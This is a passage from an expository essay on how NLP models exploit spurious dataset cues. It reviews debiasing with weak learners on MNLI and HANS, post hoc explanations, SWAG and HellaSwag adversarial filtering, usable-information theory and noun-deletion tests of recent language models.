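But a dataset may also contain a cue that the weak learner cannot detect, such as Feng and colleagues' pairs of code words. If the weak learner is uncertain on the examples this cue would solve, those examples fall in the middle row. The main model receives the ordinary training signal on them and can learn the code just as it would without debiasing. If the weak learner is confidently wrong on one of these examples, the example pushes the main model towards the code harder than ordinary training would. In both cases, the gradient strengthens any feature that gives the correct label, whether or not the feature belongs to the task.

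### What the weak learners caught

Both methods clearly improved results on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) reports most of these results alongside its own.

| Training method | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT (Utama and colleagues) | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Reweighting, with the overlap cue named in advance | 83.5% | 69.2% |
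| Reweighting, with the shallow model | 81.4% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary BERT (Sanh and colleagues) | 84.5% | 62.4% |
| Product of experts, with TinyBERT | 81.4% | 68.8% |

Reweighting with the shallow model worked nearly as well as a method designed to target word overlap, and it worked better on a challenge set for paraphrase detection. The set contains pairs of questions that share most of their words. On the non-paraphrases, this reweighting raised BERT's F1 from 17.6 to 69.9, compared with 51.2 when the researchers specified the cue. However, BERT's F1 on the paraphrases fell from 48.7 to 43.7, so part of the change came from a general tendency to label fewer pairs as paraphrases.

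Sanh and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Debiasing raised accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the non-entailed HANS items, where the overlap rules give the wrong answer, but lowered it from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailed items, where the rules work. On items designed to make the subsequence rule fail, the debiased model was still right only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Both methods also lowered accuracy on MNLI itself by about three points. Some loss is expected when a model gives up cues that work on MNLI's test set, but discarding useful training examples could have the same effect. Utama and colleagues tried to recover some of the loss by gradually flattening the shallow model's probabilities during training, so that the suspect examples regained some of their weight. Mild flattening raised MNLI accuracy to 82.3% without lowering accuracy on HANS. In a separate test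 on the paraphrase data, flattening the probabilities completely by the end of training returned the model to its original behaviour, so it could still pick up the shortcuts late in training.

None of these scores shows which cues the weak learner had found. To find out, Sanh and colleagues took 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT had got wrong with high confidence and sorted them by hand. They chose mistakes because a cue is easiest to see where it disagrees with the correct label. In one pair, the premise asks what explains the "stunning logical inconsistencies" in a book, and the hypothesis says that nothing can explain them. The dataset labels this pair as entailment, but TinyBERT predicted contradiction.

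| Predicted label | Share of the 1,000 mistakes | Share that also contained the known cue |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 46% | 43% (negation in the hypothesis) |
| Entailment | 51% | 43% (at least five words in common) |
| Neutral | 3% | none listed |

About 86% of the mistakes therefore fit one of two shortcuts that earlier papers had described. While sorting them, the researchers noticed that words with a negative tone, such as "dull" and "boring", also seemed to go with predictions of contradiction. This cue was not on their list, which is another small point against the word "only" in premise 1. However, they left it for future work and did not check whether changing such words changed a model's predictions. They also gave no account of the 14% of mistakes that fit neither known cue, where an unknown shortcut would be most likely to appear.

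### How weak should a weak learner be?

Sanh and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger weak learners. When the weak learner had 41.4 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed HANS items but only 3% on the entailed ones. It scored 28% on MNLI, below the roughly 33% that guessing among three labels would give.

The larger weak learner had learned much of the task. It was confidently right on more of the training set, including examples it had solved in the intended way, so those examples had little effect on the main model's training. Most of the remaining training signal came from examples the weak learner had got wrong, and the main model learned to avoid the answers the weak learner would give, even when they were correct.

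Neither formula distinguishes a shortcut from the task. Both discount whatever the weak learner finds easy, which the researchers hope will be the shortcuts. That hope is reasonable only if the weak learner can learn the unwanted cues but not the task. Even a small model can be too capable for this. Ghaddar and colleagues built their weak learner from the third of BERT's twelve layers. In one version, it gave a probability of 0.77 to the correct label for a pair of sentences, one about a man's knees bothering him and the other about his being in "tip-top condition". Recognising that contradiction takes some understanding of what the words mean.

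A cue that is too subtle for the weak learner may still be much simpler than the task, and the method does not stop the main model from using it. Nam and colleagues' result offers some reassurance about cues that are harder than the task, because a network does not need them. It offers no reassurance about cues that are too hard for the weak learner but easier than the task, and this range widens as the task gets harder.

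Researchers also have to choose how weak to make the weak learner. Utama and colleagues chose their settings from the training data alone. Ghaddar and colleagues tuned theirs on the challenge sets, and report that several earlier groups, including Sanh and colleagues, had done the same. Ghaddar and colleagues acknowledge that this is not ideal, because it assumes some knowledge of the shortcuts the method is supposed to find unaided. Someone with a new dataset and no challenge set could not tune a weak learner this way.

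Both methods also need counterexamples in the training data. In another experiment, Sanh and colleagues put a code for the label in front of each hypothesis and varied how often it was correct. Product of experts helped when the code was right in most examples, but the benefit shrank as the code became almost always right, because few examples remained that the weak learner got confidently wrong. When a cue is right in every training example, as in Hubinger and colleagues' maze where every door is red, no example can be given more weight to teach the model the difference.

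### Did the gains extend beyond the known shortcuts?

The researchers set out to handle unknown shortcuts, but they measured success mainly on challenge sets for known ones. Utama and colleagues also relied on known shortcuts when they checked whether their shallow models were reliable. They trained ten copies and compared each copy's accuracy on examples that a word-overlap classifier could solve with its accuracy on the rest. Nine copies scored 79% to 85% on the first group and 56% to 59% on the second, and the tenth failed to train. In a footnote, they concede that using known cues for this check may seem "against the spirit" of the project, but argue that they needed to confirm that the models had captured the intended biases.

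Accuracy on other inference datasets is a less circular measure, since nobody built those datasets around MNLI's shortcuts. Utama and colleagues tested four. A BERT model debiased specifically for word overlap improved on two and got slightly worse on the other two. A model debiased with the shallow model improved on all four, though by only 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. This is modest evidence that a general search helps more than targeting a single cue.

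Sanh and colleagues' results were more mixed. When they trained models on SNLI and tested them on other datasets, product of experts raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 69.7% to 74.1% but lowered it on a broad diagnostic set from 55.3% to 49.3%. It even lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 78.1% on the SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, where a model that no longer relied on hypothesis cues should have had an advantage. As *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) points out, success on challenge sets does not ensure that a model has learned more robust features.

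Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested directly whether debiasing can push a model towards a cue that the weak learner has missed. They built datasets with two planted cues and debiased BERT against only one of them. One dataset used sentence pairs that require common sense, for example to work out who "he" is in a sentence about a sniper who shot a terrorist "because he had orders". Each sentence began with a phrase like "In the story". The targeted cue was a label-dependent change to the first word, and the hidden cue was whether the two sentences' openings matched.

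They scored each cue's influence on a scale where 0.5 means it had none and 1 means the predictions always followed it. Reweighting lowered the targeted cue's score from 0.92 to 0.47, so a challenge set for that cue would have made the debiasing look successful. But the hidden cue's score rose from 0.73 to 1.00. On pairs with neither cue, accuracy was no better than guessing, at 50% before debiasing and 51% after.

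Product of experts had the same effect on this dataset. A third technique, which makes the model less confident on suspect examples, did not increase reliance on the hidden cue here, but it did not teach the model the task either. The shift to the hidden cue was strongest on the tasks that BERT could not learn at all, and less complete on the easier ones. These are artificial datasets with two cues, and Ravichander and colleagues chose the target themselves instead of leaving it to a weak learner. But they note that the targeted cue can stand for the whole class of cues that a shallow model can use, in which case the hidden cue stands for all the others.

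Larger language models also show trade-offs of this kind, although the evidence concerns social stereotypes, not dataset shortcuts. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four techniques to ten models and found that reducing stereotypes about one attribute, such as gender, could worsen stereotypes about another, such as religion.

### Can explanations reveal a cue that the user does not suspect?

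A different approach is to let people inspect the trained model. Several methods explain a model's individual decisions, and some well-known demonstrations suggest that these can expose shortcuts. In one, an explanation of an image classifier's output showed that it was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. But the people who present such examples usually know which shortcut they are looking for.

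In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help a user who does not already know about the shortcut. They planted one of three cues in the training images for a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds.

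To confirm that a model relied on its planted cue, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched. They called a model "spurious" if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if they switched less than 10% of the time for every cue. They therefore knew these models' flaws for certain, which is rare in studies of natural datasets.

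They tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Concept activation measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew the cue and chose images that contained it, feature attribution highlighted the tag or the stripes. It also tended to highlight these cues in models that did not rely on them, so a user could raise a false alarm. None of the attribution methods was reliable for the blurred background. Concept activation picked out the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts. When they supplied only legitimate medical concepts, the flawed model's results were not statistically distinguishable from the normal model's.

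Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant looked at a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about the possible cues. The medians for the flawed classifier were as follows:

| What participants saw | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
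|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about the cues and had concept activation rejected the flawed model. Explanations made uninformed participants more hesitant, with a median rating of 3 instead of 4. But with training point ranking, they also gave the normal model a 3, so they may simply have found the explanations off-putting.

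The result covers image classifiers and a few methods available at the time. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) drew a different conclusion. It proposed a common measure for comparing different kinds of explanation, and argued that some may be effective for unknown cues. Even so, Adebayo and colleagues' study gives premise 1 some of its best support, because it held the model and the explanation fixed and varied only what people had been told. With concept activation, people who had been told rejected the flawed model, while the others only doubted it.

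### How newer methods check their findings

Several methods published in 2026 search for shortcuts that their users have not named. Each method has to define success without a list of the right answers, and they do this in different ways.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks an image model's internal activations into simpler components, called concepts, and uses gradients to pick out the ones likely to reflect a shortcut. The search uses no labels for the bias, but the researchers evaluate it by comparing the concepts it finds with ground-truth labels. They also test whether suppressing those concepts while the model is running reduces the bias.

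*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies models that rank images by how well they match a text. Its program uses one model to caption every image and another to extract the things the captions mention. It then checks which things are more common among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection. When one model ranked photographs of faces by how well they matched the word "person", smiling people and Asian men and women were overrepresented among the top-ranked images.

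The researchers first tested the program on biases that they or others had planted. They also ran the same search on a second collection of faces, and 14 of the 15 associations they could compare pointed in the same direction. This second check doesn't require a list of known biases. It is good evidence that the associations belong to the models and not just to one set of photographs, although it can't show how many other associations the search missed.

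Parent and colleagues also show that the captions do not have to be accurate. Let α be the chance that the captioning model mentions a feature when it is present, and β the chance that it mentions the feature when it is absent. Then, on average,

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

As long as α is greater than β, the program gets the direction of the bias right. But if the captions never mention a feature, such as a slight blur or a particular camera's colour balance, α and β are both zero, so the observed difference is also zero, however strongly the model favours that feature. Product of experts has the same limitation when the weak learner's logit is zero.

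In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) describe the method closest to the NLI research. They show a language model batches of training examples without their labels and ask it to suggest surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. A line might check whether the hypothesis contains a negation, for instance. They then run the code on 5,000 examples and keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.

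The program then tests whether the classifier relies on the pattern. A second language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing how the sentences relate in meaning, and the program measures how far the classifier's prediction shifts. The researchers checked 100 of these edits by hand and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

On MNLI, the search produced ten patterns, including three versions of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis and hypothesis length. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. This combination strongly predicted contradiction in the data, but removing it did not shift either model's predictions as expected.

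Ravuru and Srivastava chose these two models because earlier research had already established which shortcuts they use. This let them check the method's results against known answers, but it also meant that they tested how well the method rediscovers old shortcuts. Researchers have been publishing on MNLI's overlap and negation cues since 2018, so the training data of the language model that suggested the patterns may well have included descriptions of these cues, and withholding the labels would not prevent this.

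The researchers added a control for false alarms. In film reviews, words like "wonderful" predict the label because they express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect, so a sound test should not report them as shortcuts. The search flagged ten such words or patterns in each of two review datasets. The editing stage confirmed none of the 13 that were common enough to test. This result is reassuring, but the researchers ran the control on only one model.

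Their results on toxic comments come closer to real discovery. Other researchers had labelled the comments for eight identity groups, because classifiers tend to treat any mention of certain groups as toxic. Without seeing those labels, the program found patterns covering six of the eight groups. It missed "male" and "female", but found three patterns that the labels did not cover: derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of "you". Some of these may be legitimate signs of toxicity.

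The program can find only shortcuts that can be written as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava say that it does not detect shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning. They also ran the search on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, which developers use to evaluate the models that supply rewards in fine-tuning. In most parts of the benchmark it found patterns, such as length, formatting and apologetic refusals. In the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, it rejected all 95 candidates it tried. The researchers write that the search alone cannot show whether that part has no surface cues or has cues that their code cannot express.

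## Do stronger models use cues that weaker auditors miss?

The best-documented evidence that stronger models used cues that weaker auditors missed (premise 2) comes from the SWAG dataset. Its makers knew about the flaws in SNLI, so they searched their data for similar cues and removed what they found before release, but BERT could still answer most questions without being given the question.

### Filtering out the easy answers

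*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 multiple-choice questions built from video captions. Each question gives one caption, the first words of the next, and four possible endings. In one question, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, and the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In a wrong ending, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. The right ending normally comes from the real caption. A language model wrote the wrong endings, to avoid the patterns that crowd workers had left in SNLI.

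Since a language model has habits too, the researchers tried to remove the giveaways with a procedure they called adversarial filtering:

1. The language model writes 1,023 different endings for each caption. Nine of them become the current wrong answers.
2. The researchers split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. They train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
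4. For each test question, they look for wrong answers that the classifier scores below the real ending. They replace two of these with unused endings that the classifier scores higher.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with a new split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

Crowd workers then read the surviving endings, and the researchers dropped any that the workers called gibberish.

The classifier combined four small models, each looking at different features of the text:

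- a simple network that saw the lengths of the sentences and how predictable the language model found them
- a bag-of-words model that averaged the word vectors of the second sentence
- a convolutional network that read runs of two to five words
- an LSTM, a network that reads words in order, which saw the 100 most common words and only the part of speech of every other word

The combined accuracy of the four models fell from about 60% to near chance. To save time, the researchers had used only the simple network for the first 100 rounds. Fooling that network did little to fool the four models together. Their accuracy dropped substantially only after the other three joined the filtering, so even a slightly stronger auditor could use cues that the weak one missed.

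The finished dataset looked sound. The fastText classifier, which had scored 67% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone, scored about 29% on SWAG, where guessing gives 25%. The best system the researchers tried combined ESIM, an NLI model, with ELMo, a pretrained network that represents each word in the context of its sentence. It scored 59.2%, compared with 88% for five crowd workers voting together. Zellers and colleagues warned that their filters checked only the style of the second sentence, so subtle cues probably remained.

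### What BERT could do without the question

BERT appeared the same year as SWAG and scored 86.7% on it. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on altered versions of SWAG to find out how. Without the context, it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than ESIM with ELMo had scored on the intact questions.

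The two papers together show how much each kind of model could get from the endings alone:

| Model that saw only the endings | Accuracy on SWAG |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| fastText | 26.9% |
| LSTM with fixed word vectors | 31.8% |
| LSTM with ELMo | 42.9% |
| BERT | 74.8% |

This largely meets the standard for premise 2. The data were the same, weak auditors scored close to chance, and BERT, which saw only the endings, must have used something in them. But the researchers trained a separate copy of BERT for each version, so the 74.8% shows what was available in the endings, not how much the ordinary BERT relied on it. The ordinary BERT scored 12 points higher, so the context helped.

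Some of what BERT used may also have been legitimate. An ending can be absurd in any context, and the SWAG paper gives the example of riding a horse using a hose. Such endings were deliberately not filtered out, because rejecting them takes some common sense. The result with shuffled words suggests that this is only part of the explanation, since shuffling removes most of the information about who did what to whom, although "horse" and "hose" would look odd together in any order.

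To fix this, the researchers repeated the filtering with a stronger auditor, BERT-Large, the bigger of the two standard versions of BERT. On endings from SWAG's original language model, its accuracy never fell below about 75%. Filtering can only choose among existing endings, and BERT-Large could recognise so many of them that too few hard ones were left to swap in. When GPT, a better language model, wrote the endings, BERT-Large's accuracy fell below 30%. The cues that the four small filters missed were therefore in most of the original model's writing, and no selection from it would have removed them.

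### HellaSwag then and now

Zellers and colleagues used GPT as the writer and BERT-Large as the filter to build a successor, HellaSwag, with 70,000 questions from video captions and WikiHow articles. In 2019, BERT-Large scored 47.3% on it, ESIM with ELMo 33.3%, and people 95.6%.

To estimate how future models might do, HellaSwag also filtered its WikiHow questions with weaker models. BERT-Large scored about 40% on these questions when it had done the filtering itself, before any human checks. It scored 63% when the filter was BERT-Base, which has about a third as many parameters. Filtering with SWAG's four small models hardly lowered its score. This is a cleaner test of premise 2 than the original SWAG result, because only the auditor changed. A somewhat weaker filter left in material that BERT-Large could use to score more than 20 points higher.

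The researchers did not think this was enough to solve the task. Extrapolating from the models of the time, they estimated that human-level accuracy would take a billion hours of pretraining on a single graphics processor, unless algorithms or hardware improved. Models reached that accuracy within seven years. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports 95.5% for one current model, level with the human score. Small open models also do far better than BERT-Large did. *Think Twice* (2026) lists scores mostly between 75% and 81%, including 79.4% for Qwen3 8B.

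These scores do not show how much of the improvement is common sense. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for flaws in all 10,042 questions of HellaSwag's public validation set, and compared its judgements with human ones on a sample. Gemini found grammatical errors or typos in the wrong answers of 68.6% of the questions, but in only 24.1% of the right answers. In 85.1% of the questions, at least some of the wrong answers were utterly implausible, such as the answer that changing a car seat can improve its colour if you use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

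Chizhov and colleagues then removed the question from each HellaSwag item and asked ten models to choose from the endings alone. On average, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, and all ten models chose the correct ending for the same 18% of items. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because many of the unchanged choices were wrong. They conclude that a HellaSwag score is a poor measure of common sense, though they think it can still help compare models when combined with other benchmarks.

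HellaSwag's design made it likely that stronger models would use cues its filter missed. The paper describes looking for endings that were "ridiculous to humans, yet often misclassified by state-of-the-art models". An ending that is ridiculous on its own gives the answer away to anyone who can see this. BERT-Large often could not, so it did not filter such endings out, and later models could use them without reading the question. The paper raises the possibility that future models might succeed only by finding spurious patterns, and suggests using those models to filter a new dataset.

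### No cue found by whom?

When an auditor finds no cue, the result applies only to the kinds of pattern the auditor could have learned. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this, using the example of an intercepted message in code. In ordinary information theory, the coded message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. But someone who cannot break the code can use none of that information.

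Their measure therefore depends on a family of models, V, such as all linear classifiers or all versions of BERT that fine-tuning could produce. Let *X* be the input, *Y* the label, and *f*[*X*](*Y*) the probability that a model *f* gives to the correct label. Then:

H_V(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*) that any model in V can achieve

H_V(*Y*) = the same quantity when the models receive an empty input

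I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

The last line defines usable information, which measures, in bits, how much the input helps the best model in the family V predict the label. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If one family contains another, and both can match the overall label frequencies, the larger family has at least as much usable information.

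An invented example shows how large the gap between two families can be. Suppose that half the premises and half the hypotheses in an NLI dataset contain a negation, independently of each other. The label follows an exclusive-or rule, so it is contradiction (*y* = 1) when exactly one sentence in the pair contains a negation and non-contradiction (*y* = 0) otherwise.

| Negation in the premise (*a*) | Negation in the hypothesis (*b*) | Label (*y*) |
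|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear auditor sees both features and predicts the probability of contradiction as σ(*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*). Half the pairs with a negation in the premise are contradictions, and so are half of those without one. The same is true of the hypothesis. At *w*₁ = *w*₂ = *c* = 0, the average gradient for each weight is therefore zero. Since this loss has no other low points, the auditor can do no better than predicting 50% for every pair. That costs 1 bit per example, exactly as much as predicting without any input, so the usable information is zero. (A straight line can put three of the four cases on the correct side, but no linear model can give better probabilities than 50% on average.)

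If the auditor can also use the product *ab*, it can predict every label, because *y* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. The usable information is then 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way label. The linear auditor's report of "no cue" would be correct for linear models but wrong for almost any neural network. Unlike the hypothesis-only test, the linear auditor had access to both sentences, but it failed because it could not combine their features nonlinearly.

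Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, applied the measure to real datasets. They fine-tuned one model on the inputs and another on empty strings, then compared the log-probabilities each gave the correct labels. For BERT, SNLI's full sentence pairs held about 1.19 bits of usable information, out of a maximum of about 1.58 for three labels. The hypotheses alone held about 0.57 bits, nearly half as much. The full pairs still held about 1.11 bits after their words were shuffled. *Data Checklist* (2024) proposes unit tests for datasets based on the same measure.

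It may seem that auditors should always use the largest model available. But an auditor has only a sample of the data, and a larger family needs more examples to give a reliable estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate is off by no more than

4*R* + 2*B* √(2 ln(1/δ) / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of examples, *B* limits how large the log-probabilities can be, and *R* measures how easily the family can fit random noise. With 10,000 examples, *B* = 5 and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 0.27 nats, or 0.39 bits. A cue could provide less information than that and still be useful to a model. With a million examples, the term falls to about 0.04 bits, but *R* can still be large for a big neural network. In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that as their models trained for longer and began to overfit, the estimated information declined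 well before accuracy did. A small auditor can therefore test a narrow range of cues fairly reliably, while a large one can test more cues but less reliably.

A larger model can also be the weaker auditor. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, studied datasets for training programs to tell human writing from machine writing. In some of them, the human-written abstracts had kept the line breaks and double spaces of their source files, while the machine-written ones were mostly unbroken blocks of text. In one such dataset, a logistic regression that used 27 surface features, such as the rate of line breaks, reached an F1 score of 0.995. RoBERTa reached 0.996, but DeBERTa, a more recent language model, reached only 0.687. DeBERTa is far more complex than the logistic regression but cannot reproduce it, because DeBERTa's tokenizer,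 which cuts text into pieces before the model reads it, discards line breaks and repeated spaces. An auditor built on DeBERTa would therefore miss a cue that someone could find by counting line breaks in a spreadsheet.

### Deleting the nouns

Current language models also score well on familiar benchmarks after researchers remove much of what a person would need to answer. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on MNLI and on ANLI, an NLI dataset whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. The researchers deleted every noun from both sentences in each pair. In an invented example, "The committee approved the budget" and "The committee never approved the budget" would become "The approved the" and "The never approved the". A reader could still guess contradiction from "never".

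To compare systems that start from different accuracies, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

*R* = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

A system that fell from 90% to 70% on a three-way task would keep about 65% of its above-chance accuracy. Deleting words also made some models give almost every item the same answer. Muse Glimmer 30B, for instance, chose one label for at least 96% of the damaged MNLI items. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each answer's average score before picking the highest, where they had the models' scores for each answer. Without this correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have appeared to keep 22% of its performance on MNLI instead of 49%.

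The last two columns of the table show results on new items that the researchers wrote for the study.

| System | MNLI | ANLI | New items, MNLI style | New items, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
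| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

Every system that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, did not follow this pattern, but its results cover only 400 items per task.

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorised it. OLMo's makers have published its training text, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a closely related version of that text for the benchmarks' premises. They found about 21% of MNLI's premises and more than 70% of those in ANLI's first two rounds, so models lost more on the dataset with more familiar source text. Models also did not lose less on items whose premises were found than on other items.

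The new items give a more direct test. The researchers took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write the hypotheses. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions and examples, while others followed instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. After volunteers checked the labels, 168 MNLI-style items and 148 "cue-free" items remained, along with 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

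When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. The researchers then kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed "not", "never" and other function words. The seven models tested this way kept 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the cue-free ones. Reliance on cues in the function words can explain this reversal, but memorisation cannot, because the items were new.

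These cues were well known, so the result shows only that modern models still use old shortcuts. It may also miss some of the shortcuts they use. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis separated items with cues from items without them using a logistic regression on single words and pairs of adjacent words in the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that a stronger classifier might find cues in the items this one gets wrong. Their classifier still scored 41.9% on the "cue-free" items, above the 33% expected from guessing. When the nouns were removed from those items, the language models kept 37% to 57% of their performance. Some of this remaining performance may come from valid inferences based on the other words, and some from cues that nobody has described.

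The results on MNLI itself offer one hint of such cues. When the researchers deleted nouns, OLMo 3 and Qwen3.8 generally maintained their performance better on items that the simple classifier could solve. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 showed no such advantage, yet still kept 36% to 56% of their performance. The researchers suggest that these models may be using cues their classifier cannot detect, such as word overlap between the sentences. They also cannot rule out memorisation, because the training data are secret.

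### Does a larger model rely on shortcuts more?

If stronger models relied more on shortcuts, larger models should lose more performance when researchers remove the real evidence or reverse a cue. Most of the evidence does not show this. The OLMo 3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which were trained on the same data, kept 68% and 70% of their MNLI performance when nouns were removed. All eight models in the noun-removal study also scored 93% to 98% on intact items that lack the best-known cues, so they can do the task without those cues.

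*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) found no consistent effect of size either. In one experiment, 90% of the fine-tuning data contained a misleading cue. Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters had accuracies of 33.8%, 33.4% and 31.4% with one training method, and 35.8%, 37.2% and 38.2% with another. With a third method, the smallest model did best and the middle one worst.

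In earlier work, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that larger models and more pretraining could reduce reliance on a cue. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested this with HANS and with PAWS, a challenge set for paraphrase detection.

| Model | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base without pretraining | 49.9% | 40.6% |
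| BERT-Base | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-Large | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-Base (ten times more pretraining text) | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large (ten times more pretraining text) | 77.1% | 39.5% |

The improvement on HANS came from a small number of counterexamples in the training data. The researchers counted 727 pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the premise does not entail it. Pretrained models learned more from these rare pairs than other models did. When the researchers removed these and other non-entailed pairs with high word overlap, most pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect.

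PAWS requires models to make finer distinctions, such as between "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The training data contained only 247 similar counterexamples, which Tu and colleagues think was too few. Their results are therefore encouraging only for cues that sometimes fail during training.

The HellaSwag results help to separate the ability to use a cue from reliance on it. The breakdown that Chizhov and colleagues give for two sizes of Qwen 2.5 leads to these figures:

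| Model | With the question | Endings only | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 66% | 48% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 84% | 62% | 63% |

The larger model scored much higher from the endings alone, so it was better at using the cues in them. But it also gained more from seeing the question, 22 points compared with 18 for the smaller model, and the share of its performance that it kept without the question was only slightly higher. Among the other models in the study, that share was 56% to 60% for six of the seven small ones and 65% for OLMo 2 32B. A stronger model can therefore use more cues without depending on them for a much larger part of its performance.

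Nam and colleagues showed with coloured digits that a network adopts a shortcut when the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. Extra capacity lets a model learn subtler cues, but it also makes the task easier to learn. Which effect is stronger could differ from one cue to the next, which may explain why size alone does not predict how much a model will rely on shortcuts.

Premise 2 therefore holds as a claim about what stronger models can do, and SWAG shows that they sometimes do it. This undermines a clean report from a weaker auditor, which provides little evidence about cues that only the stronger model can use. It does not show that a stronger model is more likely to be relying on such a cue.

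Voznyuk and Grabovoy measured detectors' reliance on formatting directly. They added human-style line breaks and punctuation to machine-written abstracts without changing any words, and compared the effect with that of adding machine-style formatting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human-style formatting lowered one public detector's "machine-written" score by an average of 0.23 more than the machine-style formatting did, and another's by 0.13 more. Both detectors are versions of RoBERTa and can read line breaks, but they learned to rely on them to different degrees. The score of a third detector, trained to resist paraphrasing, barely changed, but it had classified only about a quarter of these abstracts as machine-written before the edits. Applying the same kind of edit to small and large models from one family would directly test whether reliance on a cue grows with size.

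## What does a good score on a challenge set show?

On half of HANS, the word-overlap rules always predict entailment and the correct answer is always non-entailment, so a model that follows the rules gets the answer wrong. If a model gets 90% of these pairs right, the rules can have decided at most 10% of its answers on them. The other half of HANS is needed because a model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 100% on the first half without understanding anything. Sanh and colleagues' over-corrected model came close to this, with 97% on the first half and 3% on the second.

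A good score on both halves therefore shows that the named shortcut, in the form tested, does not determine the model's answers on those examples. The model could still use another shortcut, or the same one on other kinds of sentences. It may also have learned something about the challenge set itself.

### Learning the test instead of the task

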